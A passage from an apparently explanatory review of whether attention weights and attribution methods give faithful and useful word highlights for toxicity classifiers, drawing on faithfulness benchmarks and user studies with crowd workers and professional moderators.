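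The two methods were also close on plausibility. LIME agreed slightly better with the human marks on the recurrent network (a token F1 of 0.386 against 0.369), and attention agreed slightly better on BERT (0.497 against 0.468).

### Disagreement among the methods

A team that stops using attention for highlights must choose another method, and the alternatives often disagree. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from the length of BERT's gradient, the lowest from both gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier associates certain names with good reviews could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

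Such disagreement is common on transformers. The same group's later study showed it for film reviews, and *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern across five datasets, where Kendall's tau averaged 0.43 on a BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Agreement was also lower when the classifier had to compare two texts than when it judged one.

Neely and colleagues defend the methods by arguing that several different rankings may be equally faithful, since each captures only a narrow part of what a model does. This argument applies equally well to attention. It doesn't justify every disagreement, however, because when a planted token decides the label, a method that ranks it below ordinary words is wrong.

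### Large language models

Leave-one-out and LIME, like the tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, run the classifier on text with words removed, which Bastings and Filippova concede is a weakness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues think the problem is much worse for large language models. Their position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), is mainly about the explanations that such models write for their own answers. They point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, that altered text can make it refuse to answer, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A model may even keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed, because it relies on what it learned in training.

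The last of these is not entirely a failure of the test. As Herrewijnen and colleagues say, an explanation that attributes a decision to certain words looks unfaithful if the classifier makes the same decision without them. The other three are harder to dismiss, since they can change the output for reasons unrelated to a word's importance.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a gentler kind of test, which does not delete whole groups of words outright. It keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to the word's score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and the usual gradient methods about 20, and the random scores came out as more faithful on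 sufficiency (0.132 against about 0.09). To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise every score s_i to a power α, chosen for each text so that

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens and π is the share of the text to keep. They then average the results over many values of π. In this version a higher score is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

With that correction, raw attention from the last layer did about as well on sufficiency as gradient times input. On the two models tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, attention averaged 0.493 and 0.461, gradient times input 0.504 and 0.467, and random scores 0.427 and 0.365. On comprehensiveness, attention averaged less than DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, on one of the models, mostly because of one of the five datasets, a set of yes-or-no questions with unusually large values. Across all five datasets,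 attention averaged 0.768, DeepLIFT 0.887 and random scores 0.779. Without that dataset, attention averaged 0.57, DeepLIFT 0.55 and random scores 0.50.

Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text, far more than a moderator's screen would highlight. They couldn't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context to do the task. Either way, the case for replacing attention with gradients is much less settled for large language models than the planted-token results suggest it is for BERT. None of Huang and Chan's datasets consists of abusive text.

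### Can people use highlights to catch mistakes?

A faithful highlight could still be useless to the person who sees it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates an explanation's utility, or whether it helps someone reach a goal, from its faithfulness and plausibility, and holds that researchers have to measure utility with people.

Highlights might expose a classifier's errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used SHAP, which estimates each word's average contribution over many combinations of words, to explain a toxicity classifier. In some harmless comments that the classifier had flagged, SHAP highlighted a single swear word or political term. If the classifier did react to that word, the highlight is correct and the classifier is at fault, although the paper counts such highlights as a weakness of SHAP. A moderator who saw the highlight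 could overrule the flag.

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested whether people do this. They chose 96 Wikipedia comments, deliberately including many that their classifier got wrong. They had 54 crowd workers rate each comment, then had another 480 workers guess what share of those raters had called it toxic, choosing from four bands that ran from "under 25 per cent" to "over 75 per cent". Workers in the second group earned five cents for each correct guess. The classifier chose the right band for only 37.5 per cent of the comments.

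The highlights came from a form of attention, but not from softmax weights. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), the same researchers had trained one network to select words from a comment and a second to judge the comment from those words alone. A further component searched the discarded words for toxicity that the first network had missed. Because the second network receives only the highlighted words, the highlights are tied much more closely to its decision than ordinary attention weights are. Of the two alternatives, one highlighted only the most toxic passage, and the other highlighted words from a fixed list learned by a simple classifier.

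| What participants saw | Correct band | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and one passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
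| Prediction and listed words | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

No kind of help made participants more accurate. They followed the prediction whether it was right or wrong, and highlights did not change how often they agreed with it overall. Highlights alone led participants to miss significantly more toxic comments and raise significantly fewer false alarms, presumably because they read the highlighted words closely and skimmed the rest. Highlights also made them more willing to question a prediction that a comment was toxic, but less willing to question a prediction that it was harmless, which usually came with nothing highlighted. This is dangerous with implicit abuse, where a classifier may find no word to highlight.

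The only benefit of the highlights was speed. People took 1.9 seconds less per comment with them than with the prediction alone, but this just matched the speed of people who had no help. The people without help also had the highest accuracy in the table.

The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, so a smaller benefit is possible. Carton and colleagues used crowd workers without a moderation policy and showed them comments without their conversations. A real classifier would also be right far more often. Their highlights had no shading to show degrees of importance. Still, a fixed word list did about as well as the attention network, which suggests that more faithful highlights would not have helped either.

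### What people learn about the classifier

Highlights might instead teach people how a classifier behaves in general. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), participants edited texts to make a classifier less confident. During practice, some saw highlights of the words that mattered to the classifier. With a BERT classifier, people who saw highlights from popular methods did no better than people who saw no explanation. People did improve when the highlights came from a simple linear model that imitated BERT but gave each word the same score in every text. People seem to learn more easily from consistent word scores than from highlights that change with the context.

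*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) has little bearing on this debate, despite its sweeping title. Akula and Zhu randomly divided 180 psychology students among eight kinds of explanation and a group with none, and asked them to predict when an image classifier would identify a bird correctly. Five of the eight explanations were heat maps of important image regions, which the paper calls attention-based, but none of the five displays attention weights. They include LIME, which Bastings and Filippova count among the alternatives to attention. The classifier was a convolutional network without an attention layer of the kind at issue here.

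The students who saw heat maps predicted the classifier's successes and failures no better than those who saw nothing. Students who were shown examples of how an image would have to change to get a different label, or shown which concepts the classifier had used, did significantly better. On a scale from 0 to 9, students rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. If Akula and Zhu's results carry over to text at all, they count against highlighting by attribution methods at least as much as against highlighting by attention.

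### Tests with professional moderators

The most encouraging result comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. They saw a third of the posts without help, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with labelled highlights. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

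Moderators took 18.1 seconds per post on average. The policy rule made no difference, but the labelled highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post (7.4 per cent), or about 18 minutes over 800 posts, without any significant loss of accuracy. Of the 25 moderators, 9 became significantly faster, 13 did not change and 3 became slower. The three who became slower had all worked with the labelled highlights first, before getting used to posts unlike those on their own platform. Afterwards, 84 per cent of moderators said they preferred the labelled highlights.

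Calabrese and colleagues used human-written highlights because the best available system reached an F1 of only 53 per cent at generating them. To imitate a classifier's errors, they gave 10 per cent of the posts a wrong explanation and included another 10 per cent that broke no rule. They edited these deliberate errors by hand because they feared that obvious mistakes would lead moderators to ignore the explanations. The study therefore estimates what very good highlights could achieve, and attention weights fall far short of that standard. It also had no condition with unlabelled highlights, so the gain may come from the labels naming the target and type of attack, which an attention layer cannot supply, rather than from marking words.

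Explanations written as sentences may help more than highlights with implicit abuse. In *BiasX* (2023), more than 450 participants judged posts with no explanation, with only the targeted group named, or with a short statement of the stereotype that the post implied. The statements helped them recognise subtly toxic posts. Experts wrote some of the statements and GPT-3.5 generated others. Their quality mattered, because GPT-3.5 sometimes missed a veiled insult and its explanation could then do harm.

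Recent work on moderators has mostly studied kinds of help other than highlights. *HateBuffer* (2025) rewrote or altered hateful passages to spare the people reading them, and found no difference in their fatigue or negative emotions afterwards. The one study with results in favour of showing people attention is from 2019. Bastings and Filippova cite it as Strout and colleagues' finding that people finished a task faster with attention trained on human highlights than with ordinary attention or random highlights. Pavlopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2017 to show moderators a classifier's attention weights when its prediction for a comment was uncertain, but none of these studies tested that with working moderators.

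The comments that reach moderators may also need different highlights from those attention tends to give. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the tweets that hate speech classifiers ranked highest, which a platform would send to human reviewers first. On average across languages, 38 per cent of the top 0.5 per cent were offensive but attacked no protected group. Highlighting the swear words in such a tweet shows a reviewer what made it look hateful, but to decide whether it breaks a rule on hate speech, the reviewer has to find out whom it is aimed at.
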